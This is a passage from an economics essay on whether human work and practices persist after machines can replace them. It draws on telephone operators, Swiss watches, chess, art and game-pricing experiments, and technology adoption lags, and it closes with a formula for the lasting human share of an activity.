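To find out what happened to the women who lost their jobs, Feigenbaum and Gross linked operators in one census to their records ten years later, using family trees to trace those who had changed their names at marriage. They compared them with operators in cities that had not switched and with similar working women in the same neighborhoods. Operators in cities that switched were 8 percentage points less likely to still be operators, a reduction of about a third. Those who had been over 25 were about 7 percentage points less likely to have any job. Those who still worked were about 10 points more likely to have moved to a lower-paying occupation. These effects would be larger if turnover had not been as high as 40 percent a year, which meant that many operators left within a few years anyway.

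Young women who reached working age after the switch did much better. The share with a job did not fall. Among those who worked, the share who were operators fell by 1.5 percentage points, while the share who were waitresses rose by 0.8 points and the share who were typists or secretaries by 0.5. On average, their occupations paid about 1 percent less. Most of the additional secretarial jobs were in industries that had not employed secretaries before, which suggests that employers found new uses for workers whom the telephone company no longer needed. The recovery was weaker in manufacturing cities and during the Depression.

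So automation mainly hurt women who had made a career of the job, and they had no part in deciding when it would end. Employment among younger women recovered, which is encouraging about machines that replace one occupation at a time. It is much weaker evidence about AGI, which could also do the jobs younger women took instead, such as typing.

### Lift attendants

Lift attendants had even less protection. Push-button lifts existed by the early 20th century, though attendants remained common in large American buildings until after World War II. Each building's owner decided whether to keep them and paid their wages, which tenants ultimately covered in their rent. A neighboring building without attendants could therefore charge less. Few passengers would have rented a different office to keep an attendant, even if they liked having one.

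The economist James Bessen examined what had happened by 2010 to the roughly 270 occupations listed in the 1950 census. Only one, lift attendant, had disappeared mainly because of automation. Others had disappeared because people no longer wanted the service, as with boardinghouse keepers, or because the technology had become obsolete, as with telegraph operators.

This count offers limited reassurance, because an occupation can lose nine tenths of its workers and still be on the list, as telephone operators were. Bessen's result is good evidence that machines have usually taken over some of an occupation's tasks and left the rest to people. But that pattern depended on machines being unable to do the remaining tasks, and AGI would be able to do them.

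### The fall and return of the Swiss watch

Swiss watchmakers lost most of their market and later recovered much of its value. In 1945 they had more than 80 percent of the world watch market, according to the magazine Works in Progress, and nearly all their watches were mechanical, meaning they ran on a spring. Business still looked excellent in 1974, when Switzerland exported 84 million mechanical watches and movements, according to FEE, an American free-market foundation. But battery-powered quartz watches, which keep time by the vibrations of a crystal, were more accurate and soon became much cheaper. By 1983 two thirds of the jobs in Swiss watchmaking had gone. That year the historian David Landes wrote that the craftsmen's time had "come and probably gone."

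Landes was wrong about the craftsmen, at least financially. *Technology Reemergence* (Raffaelli, 2019) uses the watch industry to explain how an old technology can find a growing market again after a new one has replaced it. The figures below come from an earlier version of that research, *Mechanisms of Technology Re-Emergence and Identity Change in a Mature Field* (Raffaelli, 2013), except for the last entry, which comes from a 2006 dissertation, *The Renaissance of the Swiss Watch Industry*.

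| Period | Swiss share by value | Swiss share by number of watches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the quartz crisis | 55% | 45% |
| About a decade later | About 30% | 10% |
| 2000s | 55% (2008) | "A tiny fraction" |

The two columns are linked by price. If the Swiss make a share s of all watches and theirs cost p times as much as other watches on average, their share of the value is

V = s·p / (s·p + 1 − s)

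The figures imply that a Swiss watch cost about one and a half times as much as a foreign one before quartz, and almost four times as much a decade later. Even at the bottom of the crisis, then, the Swiss had kept far more of their revenue than of their volume. To earn 55 percent of the value with 2 percent of the watches, they would have to charge about 60 times as much as everyone else.

A forecast that some human activity will keep "half the market" could therefore mean that people still do half the work, or that they do a small part of it for rich customers while almost everyone else uses the machine. Revenue is a poor guide to the number of jobs unless the expensive version also takes much more labor. A mechanical watch does take more labor than a quartz one, but part of its price pays for gold, advertising and the brand.

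The Swiss figures also overstate the comeback of the mechanical watch, because they cover all Swiss watches, including the cheap quartz models that the Swatch Group, founded in 1983, used to help keep the industry alive. Quartz also caused only part of the decline. The Swiss share had already fallen far below its 1945 level before quartz watches took over, partly because Japanese companies had learned to mass-produce good mechanical watches.

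Individual buyers decided this contest. Swiss companies could choose what to make, but they could not stop a customer in New York from buying a Seiko, and rivals undercut them within a few years. The companies and their workers bore the losses from the delay. AT&T was in nearly the opposite position, which probably explains why the Swiss industry collapsed in about a decade while American telephone operators took six decades to disappear.

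Habit doesn't seem to explain the return of mechanical watches, since someone who bought their first in 2008 had probably grown up with quartz. According to Raffaelli, the Swiss watch changed from a precision instrument to a fashion accessory and then a luxury, as industry leaders found new ways to describe its value. Mechanical watches could lose buyers to a better timekeeper in 1960, when people bought them to tell the time. By 2008, buyers had the time on their phones and wanted craftsmanship or status, which greater accuracy didn't provide. Like horses, mechanical watches survived by serving a different purpose. People may keep going to cafés with human staff and watching human chess players for similar reasons.

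Raffaelli emphasizes leadership and marketing, but the world's rich also had much more to spend in 2008 than in 1983, and luxury brands of many kinds did well. It is hard to say how often such comebacks happen. Raffaelli chose the watch industry because it had come back, and mentions fountain pens, streetcars and vinyl records as other examples. A fair sample would also include slide rules, telegrams and carbon paper, which once supported large industries and have not returned as luxuries.

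## Whether buyers want human work when AI does it as well

Mechanical watches survived because buyers came to want something quartz watches could not give them. After AGI, many workers would be in the watchmakers' position, with machines doing the same job as well and more cheaply. These workers' prospects would depend on the human premium, the extra amount buyers pay for a good or service because a person made or provides it. The best evidence on this premium comes from fields where machines already match or outperform people, but there are still few of them.

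### Chess and coffee

Chess has become far more popular since a computer beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match in 1997, even though a phone can now beat any human player. Chess.com, the largest site for playing online, had 35 million accounts in June 2020 and has 277 million now (Averre, *Chess is booming*, 2026). People played nearly 2.8 billion games there between July and September. Many of the accounts are dormant. *The Board Report* (2026), the company's quarterly review, gives an average of 9.7 million daily users for the first quarter, which is about 4 percent of the membership but 18 percent more than a year earlier.

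Chess.com users can play against a machine, and some do, but on a single day in February the site hosted 23 million games between two human players, according to *State of Chess* (2026). Players also object when an opponent secretly uses a chess engine, even though the engine plays better moves than an honest opponent would. *Bears, Bullet, Brilliant* (2026) reports that in June the site closed 148,623 accounts under its fair-play rules, which forbid computer help.

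Most of these people joined long after engines had overtaken the best humans, so old habit cannot explain their interest. They are newcomers in the sense used earlier, and their wish for a human opponent looks like a lasting preference. The boom came mainly from the pandemic and the Netflix series *The Queen's Gambit*. Chess might have grown even faster without engines, but better machines did not destroy the demand for human play.

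Chess is weaker evidence about jobs, because most of the demand is for playing, which people do without pay. Viewers watched 3.9 million hours of Chess.com's broadcasts in the first quarter, or about 24 minutes per daily user over the three months. Averre calls the game "commercially underdeveloped." Those who do watch want human players, and engines are now part of the broadcasts. At this year's world championship in Geneva, grandmasters commentate while AI tools predict moves and estimate each player's chance of winning, according to ChessBase's *World-class commentary meets cutting-edge technology at Salesforce FIDE World Championship Match* (2026).

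The same people who insist on a human opponent seem content with a software coach. *The Board Report* counts a million users of the site's new software coaches, some of which are named after real players. The default coach for new users in India will soon be one named after the former world champion Viswanathan Anand. Anand could not teach them all himself, so most of these users probably had no human coach to give up.

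Chess also differs from most work because nobody needs the moves. The product is the contest between two people, so a machine can't supply it by playing better. Coffee is a more ordinary case, since customers presumably want the drink. In *What will be scarce?* (2026), the economist Alex Imas points out that the technology for making Starbucks drinks with little labor has existed for years. Starbucks automated more of the work and tried to run its stores with fewer people, then decided this was a mistake. It is now cutting back automation and hiring more baristas per store. Its chief executive, Brian Niccol, said that handwritten notes on cups, ceramic cups and better seats had led more customers to stay.

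Of those three improvements, only the notes need a person. Starbucks changed several things at once, and Imas gives no figures for staffing or sales, so we can't easily tell how much customers value the baristas. The automated stores may also have been slower or less pleasant, and so an incomplete substitute. And people who only want coffee can get it from a machine at home, so Starbucks customers probably care more than most people about the rest of the visit. The reversal is still some evidence that customers value the baristas, because a company with thin margins had good reason to save on wages if its customers did not mind.

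### Jobs people would reserve for humans

Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School asked 2,357 American adults which jobs they would let AI take over (*Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*, Harvard Business School AI Institute). Each person rated a sample of 940 occupations twice, first considering AI as it was and then imagining AI that did the job better than humans and at lower cost. Support for automation rose from 30 percent of occupations to 58 percent. Much of the initial resistance was therefore about performance and should fade as AI improves.

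Friis and Riley found that respondents rejected automation for 12 percent of occupations, however good the AI was. They measured moral repugnance, the feeling that using AI for a job is wrong whatever the benefits, on a scale from 1 to 7. The blog post *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026) lists the occupations with the highest and lowest scores.

| Highest repugnance | Score | Lowest repugnance | Score |
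| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clergy | 5.91 | File clerks | 2.17 |
| Childcare workers | 5.86 | Search marketing strategists | 2.31 |
| Marriage and family therapists | 5.64 | Transportation planners | 2.38 |
| Administrative law judges and hearing officers | 5.62 | Switchboard operators | 2.52 |
| Athletes | 5.52 | Biostatisticians | 2.54 |

For another 30 percent of occupations, respondents did not support automation even with better and cheaper AI, but did not rule it out on principle. The study collected 23,570 ratings, about 25 for each occupation, so the scores for single occupations are rough. Occupations also differ greatly in size, so 12 percent of occupations could be much more or much less than 12 percent of jobs.

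Dealing with the public does not seem to protect a job by itself. Friis and Riley list cashiers among the workers people would let AI replace before it can. Switchboard operators also score near the bottom, although Bell's managers once prized their attention to callers. Few people alive today have depended on an operator, and attitudes to some of the jobs in the left-hand columns could change in the same way once people get used to doing without them. Therapy may be different, because an operator's courtesy was a small part of a telephone call, while a therapist's attention is much of what the client pays for.

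A moral objection can protect a job even where buyers would not pay more for a human. Someone who merely prefers a human barista will go to a café that has one, but someone who thinks it is wrong for an AI to judge court cases may want to forbid it for everybody. *What will remain for people to do* distinguishes "preference limits" to automation from "moral limits," which apply where people believe that a human must exercise moral judgment. If enough voters believe this, the law can reserve the job for humans, whatever individual customers would choose.

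Some of these beliefs seem firm. Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence* presents research by de Mello and colleagues, who found that most American opponents of AI would not change their minds even if it proved safe and beneficial. People who scored one standard deviation higher on moralizing AI used it 42 percent less. The researchers measured this attitude up to 573 days before the behavior, so it probably wasn't just an excuse people invented afterward.

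De Mello and colleagues found that people have a general stance toward AI, which covers art, chatbots, legal tools and romantic companions. Friis and Riley's respondents, however, distinguished sharply between occupations. Both findings could be true if committed opponents object to nearly all AI, while everyone else objects only to AI in roles such as priest or nanny. In that case, the number of protected jobs will depend heavily on how many committed opponents there are.

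For *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues surveyed 289 American adults with experience of AI. The survey covered 45 tasks that an AI agent, a program that carries out multistep tasks for its user, could do for them. Respondents were more willing to delegate communication and travel arrangements than tasks involving mental health, physical health or their professional work. Many wanted the agent to do most of a task while they kept the final say.

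People who had already used AI for a task were more willing to hand it over. Experience may have made them more willing, or they may have tried AI because they already liked the idea. People who feared that automation would make a task less fulfilling were less willing. They would keep doing some tasks themselves, but this would not create jobs, since a person who enjoys planning a vacation will not hire a travel agent either.

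Respondents in both surveys could turn AI down without giving anything up. In Friis and Riley's second round, respondents also had to imagine an AI they had never used, and people are poor at predicting such choices. For example, some Google users came to like Bing, though they hadn't expected to.

### What buyers pay for art

In experiments, people value art less when they believe AI made it. In one exercise that Columbia Business School describes, participants valued art labeled as AI-made 62 percent less than art labeled as human-made. The "human made" label raised a work's value only when participants saw it beside work labeled as AI-generated. In some of the experiments covered in Columbia Business School's *Why AI art leaves us unimpressed*, people who saw pictures of human hardship were less likely to donate money if they were told that AI had made the images. Dolan (2026), in *People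 consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*, reports that people also judge writing more harshly if they believe AI produced it.

Graelin Mandel and Imas had participants place real bids on physical art prints whose descriptions varied in how much AI had contributed and how many copies existed. Imas reports that being the only copy added 44 percent to the value of a human-made print but only 21 percent to that of an AI-generated one. His explanation is that people see anything made by AI as easy to reproduce, however few copies the seller promises.

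These percentages measure how much exclusivity adds to the human premium, not the premium itself. If a human print and an AI print would each sell for $100 when there were many copies, they would sell for $144 and $121 as single copies. Exclusivity alone would then create a human premium of $23, or 19 percent. If the human print was already worth more when there were many copies, the premium for a single copy would be larger.

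People can value exclusivity even when it isn't a sign of quality. In an earlier experiment by Imas and Kristof Madarasz, people were willing to pay roughly twice as much for a product after learning that the researchers would randomly exclude some participants from getting it. Participants were anonymous, so they weren't showing off.

Mandel and Imas also found that even minimal AI involvement sharply reduced what people would pay, as if it had contaminated the work (reported in McGurk and Khachaturov, *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets*, 2026). This conflicts with a study described in Scientific American's *People Want AI To Help Artists, Not Be The Artist*, in which most participants said they disliked AI art but would accept it if an artist had heavily guided the software.

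Some collectors also pay well for art made with AI. A 2025 auction at Christie's brought in $728,784, including $277,200 for one work by Refik Anadol, according to *Ways of Seeing, and Selling, AI Art* (2025). But the works were by named artists, several of whom had shown in major museums and galleries, so collectors may have been paying for reputations that the use of AI did not destroy. By contrast, someone bidding on an unknown artist's print has little to go on except how it was made.

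A premium for human art also requires buyers to know which art is human-made. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, analyzed an online test in which 11,123 people judged whether humans or AI had made each of 50 pictures. The median score was 60 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. People judged their own favorite picture to be human-made 76.6 percent of the time, while other people judged those pictures to be human-made only 54.6 percent of the time. AI had made 52 percent of the pictures, and 47 percent of the people most hostile to AI art still chose one of these as their favorite. So people who sincerely want human art may still buy AI art unless they have labels they can trust.

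### A market for computer games

In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) set up a small market to test whether people would pay more for computer games designed by humans. In the first of three studies, 296 participants each designed three games by giving instructions to an AI coding agent. They started from a plain version of a familiar game, such as falling blocks, and could test and revise their design over three rounds. For comparison, an AI model wrote a single paragraph of instructions for the same coding agent, without testing or revising the result.

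The participants then acted as customers, each naming the most they would pay, up to a dollar, to play a redesigned game instead of the plain one. A spinner picked a random price. If it was below the customer's maximum, the customer paid that price and played the redesigned game for at least a minute. Otherwise, the customer played the plain game for free. Customers did best by naming their true maximum, since a higher one risked paying more than the game was worth to them and a lower one risked missing a bargain.

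Customers were willing to pay an average of $0.47 for the AI's games and $0.37 for the human amateurs' games. The second study recruited 180 people from creative industries, including 51 who developed video games or worked in the games industry. Their games also did worse than the AI's when 549 new customers tried them in the third study. Those customers rated the AI's games as more fun, more polished and more creative.

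Conlon and Schwardmann told some customers who had designed each game and left others uninformed. Across the pooled studies, uninformed customers would pay 6.8 cents more for the AI's games than for the human games, and informed customers would pay 6.0 cents more. The informed customers had noticed the labels, since they later recalled them correctly for 93 percent of the games. The uninformed customers had not worked out who designed the games, since they thought the AI's games and the human games equally likely to be human-made. Knowing that their money would go to the human designer also made no difference.

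A buyer chooses the human version when the human premium outweighs any disadvantage in quality and price:

π > (v_A − v_H) + (p_H − p_A)

Here π is the premium, v_A and v_H are what the AI and human versions are worth to a buyer who doesn't know the maker, and p_A and p_H are their prices. In the games market, the difference in quality was worth 6.8 cents, so the human designers needed a premium larger than that even at equal prices. The labels produced a premium of about 0.8 cents. After AGI, the difference in price could be a larger obstacle, since a person needs a wage to live on.

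The reported significance test implies a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly −5 to +7 cents around the estimated premium of 0.8 cents, so the experiment rules out a large average premium but not one of, say, 10 percent of the price. A minority of customers may also have strong preferences even if the average premium is small. If one customer in ten would pay 20 cents more for a human game and the rest no more, the average premium would be 2 cents, which is too small for this experiment to detect, but a tenth of a large market can support quite a few designers.

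Before seeing what the AI could do, amateur designers had predicted that their games would earn 9 cents more than the AI's, and professionals predicted 17 cents more. Most had enjoyed designing their games and were proud of them. If that holds more widely, people may keep designing games, as they keep playing chess, even if nobody pays them.

### Why people pay more for human prints than for human games

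The experiments with prints and games tested different products under different conditions, which may explain why their results appear to conflict on whether buyers care who made a product. A print hangs on a wall for years, and part of its appeal is the story of how it was made. The game lasted about a minute, and customers could judge it by how much fun they were having. Someone might well pay more for a painting by a human and not care who designed the game on their phone.

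The customers were also buying access to a game that anyone else could play. The 44 and 21 percent figures come from comparing a single copy with many copies, so they give little reason to expect a premium on a game with unlimited copies. Most goods and services delivered by software can also be copied without limit. A haircut or a live concert is more like the print, because each one happens once and for a limited number of people.

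AI wrote the code for every game, including the human ones. For each human game, an amateur designer contributed about 60 words of instructions, and the label told customers that the designer had worked with an AI. If slight AI involvement is enough to spoil a print for buyers, they would not count any of these games as human work. The experiment may therefore have measured how much people value human direction of AI, and found that they value it very little. That is still discouraging for workers, since many expect to keep their jobs by directing AI.

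The human designers were also anonymous. A label saying "another participant" designed a game creates no relationship with that person, and Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that familiarity between producers and customers might have made a difference. They are also unsure whether their results extend to markets with superstars, such as music and books. By contrast, chess fans follow particular players for years, Anadol's buyers knew his name, and a regular at Starbucks may know the barista.

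McGurk and Khachaturov propose a test that fits most of these cases, which is whether customers are buying the human's judgment, attention or responsibility, or only something these help produce. By this test, demand for human chess opponents is safe, demand for human game designers is not, and demand for human baristas is somewhere in between. They also warn that work that passes the test may be well paid without employing many people, as happened with Swiss watches.

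### Care, teaching and worship

Imas's "relational sector" covers goods and services whose value depends partly on the human who provides them, including the work of nurses, teachers, therapists and clergy. The experiments on art and games offer little guidance about such work. A patient may see the same therapist for years, and much of the value comes from what they learn about each other, which a one-minute game or a one-time bid can't measure.

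People might pay a large premium to keep a relationship with a human practitioner, but this could protect existing practitioners better than new ones. Like the Harvard employees who kept an old health plan for the sake of their doctor, a patient may refuse to leave a trusted human therapist for an AI, but might start with the AI after moving to another city. To measure how much of the demand will last, researchers would need to look at whether people choose a human or an AI for their first appointment.

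The person who chooses a service is also often not the one who receives it. Parents pick a daycare center, school boards hire teachers, and insurers decide which treatments to cover. A child may badly want a human teacher, but the school board may think one is too expensive. In the art and games experiments, by contrast, buyers chose for themselves and could see what they were getting. It takes years to find out whether a teacher was any good, and parents may trust a person more simply because they can hold them responsible.

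Prices are even less useful for studying worship, because congregations do not usually sell it and other worshippers are part of the experience. Clergy have the highest repugnance score in Friis and Riley's survey, but few respondents are likely to have had an AI minister. By 2022 much religious activity had moved into the home, so people have accepted more technology in religion than they might have predicted. But many of those watching a service on a screen were still watching a human priest.

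Software already seems to meet some relational needs. McGurk and Khachaturov cite research on people who form emotional bonds with chatbots such as Replika. They think these bonds threaten human companionship more than professional care, because a therapist chooses to attend to the client and is accountable for the result. Their argument is plausible, but it describes what clients ought to value, and nobody has yet measured what they would pay for it. Researchers could adapt the Bing experiment by paying families to try an AI tutor for one term and a human tutor for another, then making them choose between the two at realistic prices.

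### People who grow up with AI

Everyone in these surveys and experiments grew up before capable AI existed. Their parents, teachers and doctors were human, and their preference for human work may come partly from that. If so, it would take decades to fade, as brand preferences did in households that moved to another state. The participants in the games experiment are perhaps the closest we have to people who grew up with AI, since they were younger than average and 83 percent used AI tools. They showed no detectable premium for human work, but even they had encountered these tools only as teenagers or adults.

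Familiarity with AI could make people either more or less willing to use it. In the survey by Wheeler and colleagues, people who had used AI for a task were more willing to delegate that task to it, but Scientific American's *People who know more about AI art find it less ethical* reports that learning how AI art is made lowers people's comfort with it. Children who grow up surrounded by AI might take it for granted, or they might prize human attention because they get less of it. AI may also persuade them to want different things, and experiments with today's prints and games could not reveal that effect.

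Chess is the only one of these cases with a generation that grew up when machines were already better than people, and these players still want human opponents. But they learned the game from human parents and friends, in schools with human teachers. Children whose tutor, coach and favorite opponent have all been AI might feel differently, and researchers will have to wait at least another decade to ask them as adults.

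## What separates the practices that lasted from those that ended

Until those children grow up, the best guide to their behavior is what people did with earlier optional practices. The table compares the main cases. "Who pays for delay" means who loses when a practice continues after it stops being useful.

| Practice | What people kept | Likely explanation | Who decides | Who pays for delay | Can rivals undercut? | Volume and value |
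| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Daily travel | About an hour a day in England, less in the United States | Rebound, incomplete substitutes | Travelers | Travelers | No | Hours steady for decades, distance up |
| Office work | Two or three days a week for many office workers | Coordination, inertia | Employers | Employers and commuters | Yes, but few tried | American workdays away from home down from 93% to 74–80% |
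| Housework | About half of women's 1965 hours | Rebound | Households | Households | No | Fewer hours, cleaner clothes |
| Full-time paid work | A 38-hour American week | Rebound, coordination, rules | Employers and workers | Workers | Partly | Hours steady since 1970, output per person much higher |
| Farm horses | Riding, shows and racing | Incomplete substitute | Farmers | Farmers | Yes | 26 million horses and mules in 1920, 3 million in 1960 |
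| Telephone operators | Almost nothing | Incomplete substitute, coordination | Telephone companies | Companies and callers | Rarely | More operators in 1940 than in 1920, few today |
| Lift attendants | Almost nothing | Unclear | Building owners | Owners and tenants | Yes | Occupation gone by 2010 |
| Mechanical watches | A luxury | Lasting preference | Buyers | Watchmakers | Yes | Swiss watches of all kinds: a tiny share of volume, 55% of value |
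| Chess between humans | The human opponent | Lasting preference | Players | Players | No | Billions of games, little paid work |

### Who enjoys it and who pays

Practices seem to last when the people who enjoy them supply the time or money themselves, and to end when a competing producer can gain by dropping them. Chess players spend their own time on the game, and riders and watch collectors spend their own money. But farmers who kept plow horses and landlords who kept lift attendants had competitors who did without them.

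The office fits this rule badly. Some workers would have accepted lower pay to work from home before 2020, so a rival employer could have saved on wages and rent. But competition can end a practice only if somebody tries the alternative, and inexperience and the need to coordinate kept nearly all employers from trying remote work on a large scale.

Telephone operators don't fit the rule either. AT&T had few competitors, yet it replaced its operators because the machines eventually saved money. Women's housework also fell by half without any competition. People who bought mechanical watches in 1970 both enjoyed them and paid for them, but they mainly enjoyed knowing the time, and most later buyers chose quartz.

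The rule probably works as well as it does because it combines two influences. Competition mostly affects how fast a practice shrinks, as the Swiss watchmakers and AT&T's operators show. How much of the practice remains depends more on whether anyone wants it for itself and can pay for it. Competition therefore does little harm to a practice that customers will pay extra for. A monopoly can keep an unwanted practice going for a long time, but not forever.

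The reasoning also risks being circular if we judge whether people enjoyed a practice for itself by whether it survived. Bell's managers believed that callers valued the operator's attention. To test the rule fairly, someone would have to record who enjoys a practice, and why, before knowing whether it will last.

### Choosing cases by their outcome

The cases in the table are also a biased sample of optional practices, because people notice what is still around them. Someone looking for a practice that technology did not end will easily think of going out or playing chess. The sofa argument in Freewheeling Bitesize is an example.

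Social scientists call this selecting on the dependent variable, which means choosing cases by the outcome being explained. Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, gives an example from political science. Researchers who wanted to know why some developing countries grew quickly often studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico. All five governments had tightly controlled workers and unions, and many of the researchers concluded that repressing labor helps an economy grow.

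Geddes scored developing countries on labor repression, from 1 for free unions and legal strikes to 4 for the harshest treatment, and compared the scores with economic growth from 1960 to 1982. Among a group of East Asian countries, repression accounted for 56 percent of the variation in growth. Among developing countries in general it accounted for 7 percent, and the more repressive ones grew slightly more slowly. Slow-growing countries had repressed labor just as often, but they were not the ones people studied. (Geddes adds that such a simple comparison cannot prove the theory false.)

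The East Asian result shows that a sample can be biased even if nobody chose the cases by their outcome. Geddes points out that East Asian economies grew unusually fast, so choosing by region had nearly the same effect as choosing by growth. A forecaster will likewise find mostly practices that lasted among hobbies and mostly practices that ended in factories.

Even a complete list of the practices alive today would make persistence look too common, because long-lived practices stay on the list for longer. Suppose that one practice becomes optional every year, and that nine in ten die out after 10 years while the tenth lasts for 100. At any moment, about 9 short-lived practices and 10 long-lived ones will be alive. More than half of the practices on the list will then be long-lived, although only a tenth of all the practices that became optional are.

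Including horses and telephone operators in the table makes it possible to compare practices that ended with ones that lasted. But histories of automation mention these examples because they ended, so the proportion of survivors in the table doesn't show how often practices survive. Geddes recommends defining the full set of cases to which a claim applies, then studying all of them or a random sample. Bessen comes closest to this by tracking what happened to the occupations in the 1950 census, although he counts occupations that shrank drastically as survivors.

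### How long new technologies take to arrive

Nobody seems to have compiled a full list of practices that technology made optional, but economists have studied how the technologies themselves spread. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2008) estimated adoption lags, the time between a technology's invention and its adoption in a given country. Their data covered 15 technologies, from steamships and railways to MRI scanners and the internet, in 166 countries between 1820 and 2003.

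Comin and Hobijn inferred when each country adopted a technology from how its use grew, since use grows quickly soon after a technology arrives and more slowly later. They estimated that the United States adopted steam and motor ships in 1813, 25 years after the first American patent for a steamboat design. Argentina adopted them in 1868, Japan in 1901 and Nigeria in 1959. Across all the technologies and countries, the average lag was 47 years and the median was 35, with a standard deviation of 39 years. The average is 45 years in the published version of the paper (Comin and Hobijn, 2010).

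Adoption lags have become much shorter. Steamships and railways took about a century to reach half of the countries, while personal computers and the internet took less than 15 years. On average, countries adopted a technology 4.3 years faster if it was invented ten years later, and this pattern held long before computers. Comin and Hobijn say the trend "cannot go on forever," because lags would eventually fall below zero.

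In *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026) applied a similar method to 31 technologies in 139 countries and found an average lag of 41 years. The lag was 65 years for tractors, 51 for telephones, 14 for personal computers, 6 for the internet and 2 for 4G mobile networks. But newer technologies do not always spread quickly. The average lag was 56 years for solar power, which they date to 1954, and 37 years for electric cars, which they date to 1973.

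In their data, lags are about 1.1 percent shorter for each year later a technology was invented. If that trend continued, a technology invented in 2026 would have a typical lag of about eight years. The decline has been much steeper for technologies invented since 1990, but the only ones in the sample are three generations of mobile networks, which could often reuse the previous generation's towers and customers.

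These lags are a better base rate than a few famous cases, but they leave out failures. Fink and colleagues deliberately chose major technologies that both rich and poor countries had widely adopted, so their figures measure how long successful technologies took to arrive but not how often new technologies succeed.

Old practices also end gradually after a new technology arrives. AT&T still had some local operators almost 60 years after it installed its first dial telephones. Comin and Mestieri (2018), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, found that poor countries have been catching up with rich ones in how soon they adopt technologies but falling further behind in how intensively they use them. Fink and colleagues estimate that developing economies have caught up with advanced ones on mobile networks but use technologies overall only about 53 percent as intensively.

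AI could show the same gap between arrival and full use. According to Fink and colleagues, ChatGPT had roughly 500 million users a month by mid-2023, less than a year after its release. But people can consult a chatbot every day and still do most of their old tasks themselves, so fast adoption does not imply that they will give up those tasks equally fast. It is even weaker evidence about how many tasks they will keep permanently.

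### A formula for the human share

A forecast of how much of an activity people will still do needs both a speed and an end point. The simplest formula that has both is

human share = L + (S − L) × 2^(−t/H)

where t is the number of years since the machine became a real alternative and S is the share that people do at the start. L is the lasting share, the part that stays with humans after all habits and delays have worn off. H is the half-life of the habit, the time in which half of the non-lasting part disappears.

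Suppose people do 80 percent of some activity at the start. The table gives the human share under three invented combinations of L and H.

| Years | L = 15%, H = 8 years | L = 0, H = 10.9 years | L = 30%, H = 4.9 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 5 | 57% | 58% | 55% |
| 10 | 42% | 42% | 42% |
| 20 | 26% | 22% | 33% |
| 40 | 17% | 6% | 30% |

The human share after ten years is 42 percent in all three columns, but after forty years it is 17 percent in one, 6 percent in another and 30 percent in the third. The figures for the start and the tenth year alone are consistent with any lasting share from zero to just under 42 percent, depending on the half-life chosen.

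A third measurement would help in principle. If y₀, y₁ and y₂ are the human shares at three equally spaced dates, the formula implies that

L = (y₀·y₂ − y₁²) / (y₀ + y₂ − 2·y₁)

Shares of 80, 57.1 and 42.3 percent give a lasting share of about 15 percent. If the middle figure were 58.2, the lasting share would be about zero. Real surveys have errors much larger than this difference of roughly one percentage point. Two good American surveys, for example, differed by about nine points on the share of work done at home in 2023. Measuring early persistence, even several times, therefore cannot show what will last.

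The historical cases give some idea of H. If the number of farm horses had fallen at a steady percentage rate from 1920 to 1960, its half-life would have been about 13 years. The brand habits of households that moved between states had a half-life of more than 20 years. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, found that the differences between countries in their use of a typical technology shrank by 4 percent a year, a half-life of about 17 years. These numbers measure different things, but a decade or two seems a reasonable starting guess for practices that people or firms give up one at a time. Strong competition would make H shorter, and so might AI that helps people switch, for example by moving their records or teaching them the new system.

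The formula is too smooth for practices that depend on coordination or law, which can change suddenly. The number of young women working as telephone operators fell by more than half when a town's exchange switched to dial, and working from home jumped within weeks in 2020. Many technologies also spread slowly at first, as hybrid corn did, so the human share may hardly move for several years before it falls. Comin and colleagues found that the usual S-shaped curve doesn't fit either when they measured how intensively people use a technology, so forecasters can't rely on a standard curve.

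L may change over time. People might value human work more as it gets rarer, or stop caring about it as better machines appear. So the formula is mainly useful for making forecasters state the lasting share and the half-life separately, and give evidence for each.

### Evidence about the lasting share

Researchers can find the lasting share by looking at newcomers, without waiting forty years. Handel (2011), in *Adverse Selection and Switching Costs in Health Insurance Markets*, studied a large American firm that replaced its health plans and required all employees to choose from a new list, with no default option. Prices changed sharply the next year. For the best-paid families, the plan with a $250 deductible (the amount a patient pays before insurance starts) became $420 more expensive, and the plan with a $500 deductible became $1,560 cheaper. Employees who did nothing kept their existing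 plan.

Among employees who joined the firm that year, 11 percent took the $250 plan and 43 percent the $500 plan. Among those who had joined a year earlier, the shares were 20 and 26 percent. The two groups were almost identical in age, sex, income and health spending. Both plans covered the same doctors, so nobody had to stay in one to keep a doctor, unlike the Harvard employees whom Samuelson and Zeckhauser studied. The $250 plan had become at least $1,000 worse for some families no matter how much care they needed, and most of those families stayed in it. Handel estimates that the average family acted as if switching cost $2,032.

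In the formula, the 20 percent is the current share and the 11 percent is an estimate of L at the new prices. A forecaster who saw only the older group would have counted almost twice as many people as committed customers. *Switching costs, price sensitivity and health plan choice* (2002) also found that new hires respond more to prices than existing employees do. Forecasters studying AI could similarly look at patients choosing their first therapist or companies founded after the AI became available. These newcomers could still have picked up a taste for human work from their parents or previous jobs.

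Where true newcomers are hard to find, forced trials of an alternative can help show whether people prefer what they already do. Most of the Google users who tried Bing and most of the commuters displaced by the London strike went back, which is better evidence of a lasting preference than if they had never tried an alternative. But Americans resumed very little of the travel they gave up in 2020. A trial has to last long enough for people to learn the alternative and, where coordination matters, include everyone at once, as the pandemic did.

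Changes in income can help show why people keep a practice. If they keep it only because they can't afford the substitute, they should drop it as they get richer, but if they want it for itself, they should buy more of it. Farmers gave up plow horses partly because wages rose, while demand for expensive mechanical watches grew as the rich got richer. Time at home has increased more among high-income Americans than among poorer ones, which is some evidence against the idea that people value going out for itself. But the difference may be partly because well-paid jobs are easier to do from home.

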